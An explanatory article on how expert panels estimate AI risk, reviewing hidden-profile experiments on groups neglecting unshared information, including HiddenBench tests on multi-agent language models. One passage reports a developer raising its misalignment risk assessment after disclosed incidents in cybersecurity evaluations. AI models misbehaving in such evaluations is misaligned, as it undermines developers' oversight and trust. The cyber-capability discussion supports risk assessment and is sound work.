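# Do expert workshops on AI risk surface unshared information or bury it?

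## How expert judgement enters AI risk assessment

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting estimates and reasons from experts about what cannot be measured. Nuclear engineers and terrorism researchers used it long before anyone applied it to AI. In AI safety, it is used mainly to estimate what could follow from a dangerous capability. A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons. Organisers recruit a panel, often of about ten people, give everyone the same briefing and ask for numerical estimates.

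Members of an expert panel on AI risk do not all know the same things. One may have run an unpublished test, and another may have spent last month cleaning up after an attack. Since 1985, psychologists have found that groups often fail to use information that only some members have. They mainly study this with an experiment called the hidden profile, in which each member's own information favours the wrong answer but the group's combined information favours the right one. How far that finding applies to panels on AI risk is an open question, as is whether some ways of running a panel are better at keeping such information from being lost. The answer matters because regulators now ask for the kind of estimate these panels supply. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods,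 but, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), it does not define those methods.

### From a test score to a risk estimate

AI developers mostly test for dangerous capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. In cybersecurity, the usual task is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and recover a hidden string of text. The developer compares the result with a threshold and adds safeguards if the model has crossed it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that this procedure doesn't measure risk, so developers can't tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

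For a capable model to cause harm, somebody has to want to misuse it, get access to it, pick a target and beat that target's defences. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers tests of the model on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, but acknowledges that such challenges are at best a proxy for real operations, which are less neatly defined and run into active defenders. It adds that the score depends on the tools, prompts and step limits around the model as much as on the model itself. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Amazon supplements its automated cyber tests with attacks by expert red teams in realistic environments. That brings the test closer to a real attack, but someone still has to judge how many criminals would use the model and what they would do with it.

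One way to organise that judgement is to split the risk into parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four quantities for deliberate misuse:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, number of attempts or damage per success that comes from access to an AI system. Because these quantities multiply, modest uplift in two of them can matter more than large uplift in one. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $2 million of damage per success, so the expected damage is $40 million a year. If an AI system doubles the chance of success, the expected damage rises to $80 million, and if it also doubles the number of attempts,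 to $160 million. A benchmark score does not directly measure any of these inputs.

A pilot study from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, illustrates how experts supply probability estimates for risk assessment. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) considered a cybercrime group's attack on a large company and focused on one step, creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at that step at 25% without AI. The researchers then showed cybersecurity experts five tasks, in order of difficulty, from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. The fastest human team had taken seven minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with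 help from a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. Their estimates were 30–35% for the models available at the time, an uplift of 5 to 10 percentage points, and 40–65% for a model that had mastered the benchmark.

The experts based their figures of 40% and 65% on what they knew about criminals, malware and corporate defences, since neither figure can be calculated from Cybench scores. The range is wide largely because they disagreed about how much one can infer about real malware work from a capture-the-flag result.

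Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a perfect score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A newer Mythos has since completed every simulated cyberattack set by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Once the leading models all get top marks on a test, its scores no longer distinguish between them, and more of the risk estimate has to come from judgement. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, describe asking experts for estimates as partly a "compensatory mechanism" for the tests' shortcomings. They also warn that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data, so a panel cannot simply replace the tests.

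### What only one member knows

Shared information is evidence that every panel member has before the panel starts, such as a published benchmark score, the briefing pack, or the 25% baseline in the SaferAI pilot. Unshared information is evidence that only one or a few members have at that point, though it need not be secret. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who ran panels for the OECD on what current AI systems can do, observe that no expert can know every application and recent result. Sometimes only one or a few members had heard of a system that could perform the task under discussion.

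The plainest case of unshared information is an unpublished or little-known test result. In 2026, people disagreed about how good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, from the research group Epoch AI, attributes part of the disagreement to the existence of two versions of the model. Some of the benchmark results came from an early checkpoint, which was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Participants in Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model, received a much stronger version in April. On a panel with one Glasswing participant, that person might have been the only member with the better evidence.

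Some experts also know about incidents they have seen at work. Jackson and colleagues note that the public portals that track software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, even where other sources confirm that it did. The people who handled the case may be the only ones who know. Disclosing such incidents can change a risk assessment. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing added uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

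Laboratory skill is hard to put into words. A biologist who has grown a particular virus may know that beginners usually fail at a step the written instructions leave out, and that an AI system that can recite the instructions would help them less than it appears to. She may never have written this down or thought of it as evidence.

Unshared information can also be an argument that no one else has thought of. In SaferAI's later study of ransomware, nine experts at a workshop discussed whether a model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. One argument was that in older models all abilities tended to improve together, whereas newer training methods can produce a model that is excellent at technical work but not much better at writing. Anyone who accepts this argument should give a coding score less weight when estimating ransom payments. Murray and colleagues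 do not record how many of the nine had already thought of this before they met, so the study cannot show whether the discussion spread a new argument or repeated a familiar one.

AI forecasters also lack this kind of knowledge. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a group of AI models search the web and update their forecasts of catastrophic risk every week. The institute offers these forecasts as a supplement to human panels. Such models can cover far more published material than any panel, but they have no access to a test result that exists only in one engineer's notes.

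### Four formats

Baret and colleagues place methods for running an expert panel between two extremes. At one extreme, the experts talk until they agree, and at the other, they never interact and a formula combines their answers.

In a facilitated discussion, experts meet, usually face to face, and a facilitator steers the conversation, brings in quieter members and sums up along the way. The aim is generally a judgement that the whole group accepts.

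The Delphi method replaces the meeting with rounds of anonymous written estimates. Between rounds, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the panel's answers and reasons, and the experts can then revise their estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits the method's core principles to a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer. The method can handle large panels, such as the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

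In the nominal group technique, members meet and silently write down ideas, read them out in turn, clarify them, then vote privately. To estimate a quantity, they give anonymous estimates before and after the discussion, and the organisers average the second set.

In independent elicitation, each expert answers alone and a formula combines the answers. The formula may be a plain average or may give more weight to experts who did well on test questions whose answers the organisers already know.

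Many panels mix these methods. The SaferAI pilot followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts make private estimates, hold a facilitated discussion, and then make second private estimates, which are combined by formula. Users of the protocol often call it a "modified Delphi", but Baret and colleagues use the same name for a survey followed by a three-hour meeting. A study's label therefore doesn't reliably show whether its experts talked to each other.

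### Said, heard, weighed, recorded

Suppose one member of a nine-person panel has evidence that the others lack. Even if she never mentions it, it can affect the result slightly through her own estimate. If it moves her estimate by 30 percentage points and the organisers take a plain average, the panel's figure moves by a little over three. For the evidence to have a larger effect, she has to share it in speech or writing, the others have to hear or read it and then weigh it, and someone has to record the outcome. If the evidence has a 70% chance of surviving each of these four steps, and the steps are independent, it has only a 24% chance of surviving all of them.

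An expert who knows something the others don't may never share it. She may assume that everybody already knows it, or fail to see that it is relevant. A confidentiality agreement may prevent her from sharing it, and a specialist in biological weapons may think a detail too dangerous to repeat. Sometimes the organisers don't give experts enough time or space. Experts in the SaferAI pilot had five minutes to discuss each task, and a questionnaire that accepts only numbers has no place for a rationale, the written reason an expert gives for an estimate.

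Hearing means that the other members notice the evidence and understand it. In a meeting, the conversation can move on before they have understood it. In a written procedure, the coordinator may leave an odd comment out of the summary, or members may miss it among too many others. The nine experts in SaferAI's ransomware study each had 50 estimates to make and explain. That makes up to 450 rationales, and probably not every member read all of them carefully. Jackson and colleagues also report that few people know both AI and the field at risk, so a remark that is decisive to a malware analyst may mean little to a machine-learning researcher.

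Weighing evidence means changing one's estimate by as much as the evidence warrants. The standard measure of the evidence's strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a panel member gives a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, to the claim that a model can run a certain attack unaided. She then learns of a test result that is four times more probable if the claim is true. The odds become even, so her estimate should rise to 50%. Moving only to 22% would give the result too little weight, and jumping to 90% because of one vivid story would give the story too much. Experts can also fail to use evidence that everyone has been given. In the ransomware study, one expert's figure for risk with AI assistance was a third of the no-AI baseline the organisers had provided, and Murray and colleagues suspect that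 the expert ignored the baseline. This was one answer among hundreds, and the expert may have had an unstated reason for it.

Recording is an easy step to neglect. In one of the OECD studies, the organisers invited the experts to revise their survey ratings after the group meeting. None of them did, although experts had often explained in the meeting how they would now change their answers. The averages therefore left out what the experts had learned from one another, and the project team had to supplement them with an account of the discussion. An estimate can also change without the reason being recorded. On the first task of the SaferAI pilot, one expert went from 75% to 30% after the discussion, and the published table gives no rationale for either figure. The expert most likely misread the question, since Murray and colleagues mention that some experts understood the early tasks differently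 from others. But the entry would look the same if another expert had presented decisive evidence.

The reasons behind an estimate matter most when the facts change. If a panel rated Mythos Preview using results from the early checkpoint and published only its final percentage, a later reader could not tell that the April version had made the estimate obsolete.

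## The hidden profile experiments

Nobody can say for certain what evidence a real panel missed, because nobody has a list of what each member knew at the start. In experiments, psychologists decide which facts each member gets, let the group talk, and then compare its choice with the one that all the facts together support.

### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus (1985) began this line of research with *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked psychology students at Miami University in Ohio to act as a political caucus. Groups of four had to agree on which of three invented candidates would make the best student body president.

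There were 16 facts about each candidate, on matters such as hobbies, grades and dormitory visiting hours. Other students had already rated the facts, so Stasser and Titus knew which ones most people would count in a candidate's favour. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad, so anyone who saw all the facts should have preferred A.

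In one condition, every student read all the facts. In the other two, each student read ten facts about each candidate: eight that the whole group had and two that no one else in the group had. Stasser and Titus chose which facts to share so that A would look weak to every member. They gave everyone all four of A's bad points but split A's eight good points among the students, two each. In the "consensus" condition, they also gave everyone B's good points and split B's bad points, one each, so the group started out leaning towards the same wrong candidate.

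| Candidate | Full profile (good / neutral / bad) | What each student saw in the consensus condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 4 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 4 |
| B | 4 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 1 |
| C | 4 / 8 / 4 | 1 / 8 / 1 |

A looked just as weak in the "conflict" condition, but half of each group read descriptions that favoured B and the other half read ones that favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected the disagreement to bring out more of the unshared facts.

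The students read the descriptions, privately named a favourite, handed them back and wrote down everything they could remember. Each group then talked until it reached a decision, and its members filled in a second private questionnaire. Stasser and Titus had told all the students that others in the group might have facts they lacked.

| Condition | Students preferring A before discussion | Groups choosing A | Students preferring A after discussion |
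|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has all the facts | 67% | 83% (15 of 18) | 85% |
| Unshared facts, consensus | 25% | 24% (5 of 21) | 20% |
| Unshared facts, conflict | 21% | 12% (2 of 17) | 17% |

The members of every group had all the facts between them. If the groups with unshared facts had pooled them, they should have chosen A about as often as the fully informed groups did. Instead, discussion made the outcome slightly worse. In the consensus condition, 71% of groups chose B, and the proportion of students who privately favoured B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. The conflict condition was no better, so disagreement did not bring the hoped-for benefit.

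Seven of the 38 groups with unshared facts chose A, the best candidate. Each of those seven happened to include at least two members who already favoured A before the discussion.

Stasser and Titus explained this by biased sampling, meaning that groups tend to bring up and repeat shared information more than unshared information. They inferred what the groups had talked about from the memory tests. After the discussion, students in the conditions with unshared facts remembered more of the winner's good points than before, and all four group members had already read most of those points. The students did not reliably remember more of the winner's bad points, although the others could have told them several new ones.

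Candidate A was "best" only by the average rating of other students, and a third of the students who had every fact still preferred B or C. The students also had to argue from memory, whereas a panel member with notes is less likely to forget something that only she knows.

Stasser named this arrangement of facts a "hidden profile" in 1988, according to *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006).

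### Five experts and one claim

A risk panel usually estimates a probability instead of choosing between candidates, but it can make the same mistake. An invented example shows the arithmetic.

Five experts have to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. Before seeing any evidence, they put the odds at 1 to 1. All five have read the same published test results, which have a likelihood ratio of 16 to 1 against the model having the capability. Each expert also has one private item of evidence, such as an unpublished test run, with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 in favour. The five items are independent of one another and of the published results, so knowing one does not change how much another should count.

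To combine independent pieces of evidence, one multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece. An expert working alone starts at 1, divides by 16 for the published results and multiplies by 2 for her private item. That leaves odds of 1 to 8, or a probability of one in nine, which is 11%. The other four experts do the same sum and also get 11%. If *n* private items are on the table, the general formula is:

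probability = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 16)

| Private items pooled | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

So all five give the same estimate beforehand, and it is wrong, at least by the standard of what they know between them. Each has still reasoned correctly, because 11% is the right estimate from the evidence that each one has. An organiser who collected the estimates would see perfect agreement, with an average of 11%, and have no reason to suspect a problem.

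The group needs to pool all five items to conclude that the claim is probably true. If it pools only three, it arrives at 33%. If each expert has an 80% chance of mentioning her item, independently of the others, all five items come up in only about a third of meetings. When four experts share their items and the fifth says nothing, the four should end at 50%, while the fifth, who also has her own item, should end at 67%. If experts' estimates diverge after a discussion, someone may therefore be holding back evidence, perhaps without realising it.

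The answer depends heavily on the private items being independent. If all five are versions of one rumour about one break-in, the 2 to 1 ratio should be applied once, not five times. The pooled answer is then 11%, and the experts' original estimates were right. A panel that pools its private evidence needs to hear where each item came from as well as what it is.

Private evidence can also point the same way as the shared evidence, which Greitemeyer and colleagues call a manifest profile. A group choosing between candidates then loses little if its members keep their facts to themselves, because it makes the right choice anyway. But a panel's probability estimate can still be far too high or too low. Suppose the five private items each counted 2 to 1 against the claim. Each expert alone would say 3%, but the pooled evidence would give 0.2%. If the panel used 3% to calculate expected damage,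 the result would be about fifteen times too high.

### What the later experiments add up to

Researchers have repeated the experiment many times, with murder mysteries, medical cases and job applicants in place of the student candidates. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's 2009 meta-analysis, *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, statistically combined the results of 72 studies with 4,795 groups and about 17,279 people, though not all the studies used hidden profiles.

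Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch had 23 sets of results from 901 groups on biased sampling, the tendency to discuss shared information more than unshared information. The correlation between whether information was shared and how much discussion time it received was 0.69, where zero would mean equal time for both kinds. They double this to get a difference of 1.38 standard deviations. Doubling works for small correlations, and the usual formula gives about 1.9, but either figure is large. The studies varied a lot, and most of the underlying correlations probably lie between 0.39 and 0.98.

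They also looked at whether sharing helps. Across 1,490 groups, the correlation between discussing unshared information and performing well was 0.50. For openness in general, such as keeping one another up to date, it was 0.32. Able groups might both share more and decide better, so these correlations don't show that sharing improves decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998) tested this more directly in *Information pooling* by asking groups of three to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

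Some of the other correlations are discouraging for panels of specialists. Groups shared more information when their members resembled one another (0.22), and much more when more of the members could have reached the right answer alone (0.52, though from only four studies). So the groups with the most to gain from sharing information tended to share less. Groups also shared more in structured discussions, where the researchers told members to share information or gave them a format to follow (0.41).

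A smaller meta-analysis from 2010 combined 45 effects from 20 publications. Groups again discussed more shared than unshared information, but the imbalance was smaller than the researchers had expected. It was smaller in hidden profile tasks than in tasks where the options were equally attractive. It was also smaller when groups had few options to choose from and when they had less than 30 minutes to talk. The time result compares different experiments, so it doesn't show that shortening a meeting would help, but it counts against the idea that a panel only needs more time.

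Although the bias is smaller in hidden profile tasks, groups still mostly fail at them, as Greitemeyer and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. A mild bias could be enough to cause failure, since leaving out a single item in the five-expert example lowers the answer from 67% to 50%. Groups may also hear the unshared facts but give them too little weight, which counting what people mention would not detect.

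The largest meta-analysis devoted to hidden profiles is by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), who combined 65 studies. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports the meta-analysis's two main correlations with decision quality: 0.56 for coverage (the extent to which a group pools its unshared information) and only 0.25 for focus (the extent to which the group concentrates its discussion on that information).

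Suppose the five experts talk for an hour, mostly about the published test results, but each mentions her private item once. The group has complete coverage but poor focus. If they listened to each other, they have all the information they need to reach 67%, by the arithmetic above. A procedure that gets each private item mentioned once may therefore achieve more than one that tries to stop people from discussing what they all know.

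Lu and her co-authors also found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. The size of that gap depends on whether the ratio compares probabilities or odds. If fully informed groups are right 80% of the time, groups with a hidden profile would be right 10% of the time if it compares probabilities and 33% if it compares odds, so most would be wrong in both cases.

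### HiddenBench: people and language models

AI researchers have revived the experiment because developers now build systems in which several language models, known as agents, work on a problem together. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks for such groups, in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a paper presented at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They wrote three of the tasks by hand, adapted five from earlier studies of people and had the language model GPT-4.1 generate the rest.

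In one of the handwritten tasks, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate during a flood. A bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a driveway and some walking trails lead to North Hill. The shared facts make North Hill look worst, since a mudslide has blocked its trails and its school offers no privacy. Each leader also knows one thing that the others don't:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
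- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together these facts rule out both the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. Each fact proves very little by itself, and the one about the river even sounds reassuring. In one respect, this makes the task harder than the five-expert example, because each of those experts can tell which conclusion her private item supports. The leader who knows the river level can't see why her fact matters until she hears about the dam.

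Li and colleagues first tried the three handwritten tasks on people. They recruited 96 participants online, in groups of four, and gave each group 15 minutes to discuss the problem by text chat. Participants earned a dollar for a correct final answer and another if the whole group got it right. Before discussion, 12.5% of participants with a hidden profile chose correctly, which is worse than guessing among three options. After discussion, 38.5% did. Of the participants who had all the facts from the start, 60.4% chose correctly before any discussion.

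Discussion therefore closed slightly more than half of the gap between 12.5% and 60.4%. That is a better result than Stasser and Titus obtained, but it may slightly overstate the benefit of discussion, because the 60.4% is for fully informed people who had not yet talked to anyone. The student experiment suggests that they would have done better after talking, since discussion there raised support for A among fully informed students from 67% to 85%. About four in ten people also chose wrongly even with all the facts, so failure to share cannot account for all of the errors.

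GPT-4.1 agents had more trouble with the same three tasks. Their accuracy rose from 0.8% before discussion to 23.3% after it, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts, so discussion closed less than a third of the gap. Across the full benchmark and 15 models, groups of agents averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with complete information averaged 80.7%. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67.1%, and the smallest version of GPT-5 gained nothing from discussion. Models that reasoned well alone did not necessarily do well in groups.

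How language models behave in a group is weak evidence about a panel of biologists, but researchers can rerun a meeting of models and change one thing at a time. Li and colleagues did this to find out where the evidence was getting lost. On 18 of the tasks, they attached everything an agent knew to its first message, so that no agent could leave anything out. Accuracy rose to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The agents could use the facts well once they had them, so nearly all of the loss had come from facts that no agent mentioned.

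Prompting the groups to share information worked less well. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 36.7% when their instructions warned them that members had different information, and 46.7% when the instructions told them to share everything. A similar warning had little effect on the students in 1985. Another method added a "secretary", an extra agent that summarized the discussion after each round but could only include what members had already said. This raised Gemini-2.5-Flash to 71.3% on the 18 tasks but left GPT-4.1 at 24.1%.

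Li and colleagues' most practical result comes from testing a short protocol called Exchange-then-Decide on the same 18 tasks, with four agents per group. For two rounds, each agent has to state one or two facts that bear on the decision and give one reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. The protocol doesn't reveal that the agents have different information.

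| Model | Baseline, 18 tasks | Exchange-then-Decide, 18 tasks | Ordinary discussion, wider benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% | 32.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% | 55.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% | 39.4% |

The protocol improves on the baselines by 55 to 76 percentage points, but the baselines are suspiciously low. The last column shows the same models' scores after ordinary discussion on all 65 tasks, or on the 58 four-agent tasks for GPT-4.1. The protocol's scores are roughly 18 to 48 points higher than those. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it is probably closer to the benefit one should expect, which is still large for a change that takes two rounds of messages.

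Larger groups mostly did worse. With GPT-4.1, discussion raised the score of three-agent groups by 35 points and the score of seven-agent groups by less than one point. The decline was uneven, as groups of six did better than groups of five, and there were only five tasks for each of the larger sizes. Still, risk panels often have about ten members, and each extra member brings more unshared evidence that has to come out in discussion.

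Newer models still have this problem. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, ran HiddenBench tasks on 12 models. One of them, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, solved 95% of the tasks when it had all the facts but only 43% after a discussion in which the agents spoke in a fixed order. The researchers then added a controller to direct the discussion. After every message, the controller checks how far the agents disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the group is becoming confident too early. It then decides what to ask for next and which agent to ask. For example, it may send a challenge to the agent that disagrees most with the group, or ask the agent that has said least for a fact that hasn't been mentioned yet.

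Average accuracy was 83% with the best version of the controller, which follows a few fixed rules, compared with 26% for discussion in a fixed order. When Babu and colleagues removed one type of request at a time, accuracy fell most without the one that calls on agents who have spoken little. A human facilitator can also call on quiet participants. Unlike a facilitator, though, the controller can try every possible request on copies of the agents and see how each turns out before choosing one.

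## Why groups pass over what only one member knows

Calling on quiet members helps only if their silence is the problem. Psychologists have found several other reasons why groups fail to use evidence, and some apply even after every member has read it. Each reason requires a different change to how a panel works, and a few of those changes conflict.

### One chance to mention it, or five

A group can neglect unshared evidence without anyone being biased. Suppose that each member who knows an item has a probability *p* of mentioning it, independently of the others. The group misses the item only if everyone who knows it says nothing. If *n* members know it:

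chance that the item comes up = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Members who know the item | p = 0.3 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% |
| 2 | 51% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | over 99% |

In the five-expert example, with *p* at 0.3, the published test results come up in 83% of meetings and any given private item in 30%. The panel needs all five private items to get from 11% to 67%. All five come up in a third of meetings when *p* is 0.8, but in only about one in 400 when it is 0.3. At least one private item still comes up in 83% of those meetings, so an observer would usually hear somebody add something new and might well think the panel was sharing its evidence properly.

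Trained professionals show the same imbalance. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two invented medical cases, with some facts shared and the rest divided among them. The teams were more likely to discuss the shared facts, and they brought them up earlier. We would expect this order, since any of the three physicians could raise a shared fact but only one could raise an unshared one. The order suggests that the facts left out when a meeting stops early will mostly be unshared, although the 2010 meta-analysis found a smaller imbalance in short discussions.

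The chance that a member who knows an item will mention it, *p*, differs from item to item. Someone who investigates cyberattacks will probably describe the recent case that led the organisers to invite her, but may leave out an older one. Organisers can raise *p* by asking each member in turn for evidence. They can also raise *n*, the number of members who know an item, by having a second member read the evidence beforehand. At *p* = 0.3, this raises the chance that someone mentions the item from 30% to 51%. Adding members who don't know the item doesn't make a mention more likely, and may reduce *p* if they use up speaking time.

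### Bargaining over numbers

Even after a member shares a private item, the group may ignore it if members treat the meeting as a negotiation between their opening estimates. In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) studied a task closer to a risk panel's work than choosing a candidate is. Groups of three read short descriptions of students and estimated each student's grade in a course, first alone and then together. Some facts went to all three members and others to only one.

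Gigone and Hastie found that a fact influenced a group's judgement more if all three members had it before the discussion, which is called the common knowledge effect. Once they took the members' own first judgements into account, the number of people who had known the fact made no further difference. The facts seem to have influenced the group through those first judgements, which members formed before anyone spoke. The groups were no more accurate than the average of their members, and the members did not notice the effect.

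Suppose the five experts in the example compromise by taking the geometric average of their odds, which means multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root. The published results are part of all five estimates, so they keep their full weight of 16 to 1. Each private item is part of only one estimate, so averaging shrinks its likelihood ratio from 2 to the fifth root of 2, or about 1.15. Together, the five items then count for 2 to 1 instead of 32 to 1, and the panel's estimate is 11%, the same as each expert's. The panel loses most of the private evidence even though every expert used her own item correctly.

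If a panel only bargains over numbers, a formula would give much the same answer without a meeting. The facilitator has to ask what evidence lies behind each number. Asking members afterwards whether they made good use of one another's knowledge is unlikely to help, since people are poor judges of this. For example, people who brainstorm in a group think they were much more productive than people who brainstorm alone, when the opposite is true (Schulz-Hardt, 2012).

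### Judging new evidence by a first opinion

Bargaining cannot be the whole explanation, because people make the same mistake when they have nobody to bargain with. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003), each participant studied some facts about job candidates and named a favourite. Instead of joining a discussion, they then read an invented transcript of one, in which three group members disclosed every fact but reached no decision. The participants rated each fact for importance, accuracy, and how far it counted for or against the candidate, and then chose again.

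Few participants found the best candidate if their initial information had misled them. They rated facts that supported their first choice more highly than facts that contradicted it, which helped explain why they stuck with that choice.

The transcript may have made the task harder, since readers had to pick the facts out of a conversation. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, therefore used plain lists. They asked 95 students to choose between three candidates for a professorship. Some students read one list and named a favourite, then received two more lists, described as coming from colleagues. These students could consult all three lists for as long as they wanted. Others received the same three lists together and chose once, or received one list that contained everything. The researchers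 also ran ordinary three-person groups.

| How the students decided | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Alone: one list, first choice, two more lists, final choice | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Alone: three lists together, one choice | 78% (14 of 18) |
| Alone: one complete list, one choice | 87% (13 of 15) |
| In a group, each member starting with one of the three lists | 7% (1 of 15 groups) |
| In a group, each member starting with the complete list | 100% (5 of 5 groups) |

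The students in the first two rows had the same evidence on the same sheets of paper, but forming an opinion a few minutes earlier seems to have cut the success rate from 78% to 25%. The samples are small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because the first list was headed "Your information" in one condition and "Information of colleague X" in the other, and people tend to value their own information more.

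To estimate how much of the groups' failure this explains, Faulmüller and colleagues calculated how often three-person groups would choose the best candidate if each member had a 25% chance of being right after seeing all the information. If groups go with the majority, 16% would choose the best candidate, which is not reliably different from the 7% that did. If one member who has seen the answer can always persuade the other two, 58% would, so about four in ten groups would fail even with perfect sharing and persuasion.

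People can show this bias without being dishonest. They check a fact more carefully when it contradicts what they believe, so they find more faults in it. This is partly sensible, because a report that a model has done something improbable is more likely to be mistaken than a report that it has done something ordinary. But the expert formed her first opinion on a fraction of the evidence and is now using that opinion to discount the rest.

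Modestly discounting other members' evidence is enough to change a panel's answer. Suppose all five experts share their items, but each counts her own at the full 2 to 1 and everyone else's at only 1.5 to 1. Her odds that the dangerous capability is present are then 2 × 1.5⁴ to 16, a probability of 39% instead of 67%. The panel concludes that the capability is probably absent, even though everyone has heard every item.

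These results suggest that organisers should collect and circulate the evidence before they ask for first estimates. Many panels do the reverse, because a private first estimate shows what each expert thought before the others could influence her. Organisers can keep that advantage if members exchange evidence in writing, without estimates, and then estimate privately. This won't produce the 78% condition, since experts on AI risk arrive with opinions they have held for years, but they may not yet have committed to a number on the exact question.

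Writing the evidence out also helps. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* (2009), Voigtlaender, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt found that people were more likely to identify both the best and the worst option if they listed all the information and arranged it by option. Sorting it further, into good and bad points or into new and familiar ones, did not change how many people succeeded. A simple table of the evidence for and against a claim may therefore be as useful as an elaborate one.

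### Confirmation and repetition

When someone mentions a shared fact, others can confirm it, which makes it seem more accurate and relevant. Psychologists call this social validation. Nobody else in the group can confirm an unshared fact. In a hidden profile, most of the shared facts also fit the members' first opinions, so it is easy to confuse the effect of social validation with the effect of that fit. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2003), in *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung*, found that a fact's fit with people's preferences affected how they evaluated it, whether or not it was shared.

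In another experiment, Faulmüller and colleagues set students' existing opinions against confirmation by other group members. Students read an invented transcript in which the other members kept confirming facts that favoured candidate B. Some had first read facts that favoured candidate C, while the full evidence favoured A. If confirmation were the stronger influence, these students should have moved to B. Only 19% did, while 23% chose A and 58% stayed with C. The proportion who kept their first choice was also 58% when the other members' confirmations supported it. In this experiment, at least, an existing opinion mattered far more than confirmation.

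Repeating a point can sway people even when the repetition adds no confirmation. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, played people a recording about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. The best applicant had six good points and two bad ones, and a weaker applicant had three of each. Because the speakers repeated some points, listeners heard seven favourable and three unfavourable remarks about the weaker applicant, compared with six and four about the best. The repetition biased listeners' ratings even after the researchers had warned them to ignore it. It biased ratings again in a second experiment, where the same speaker repeated himself and so could not be confirming anyone else's account.

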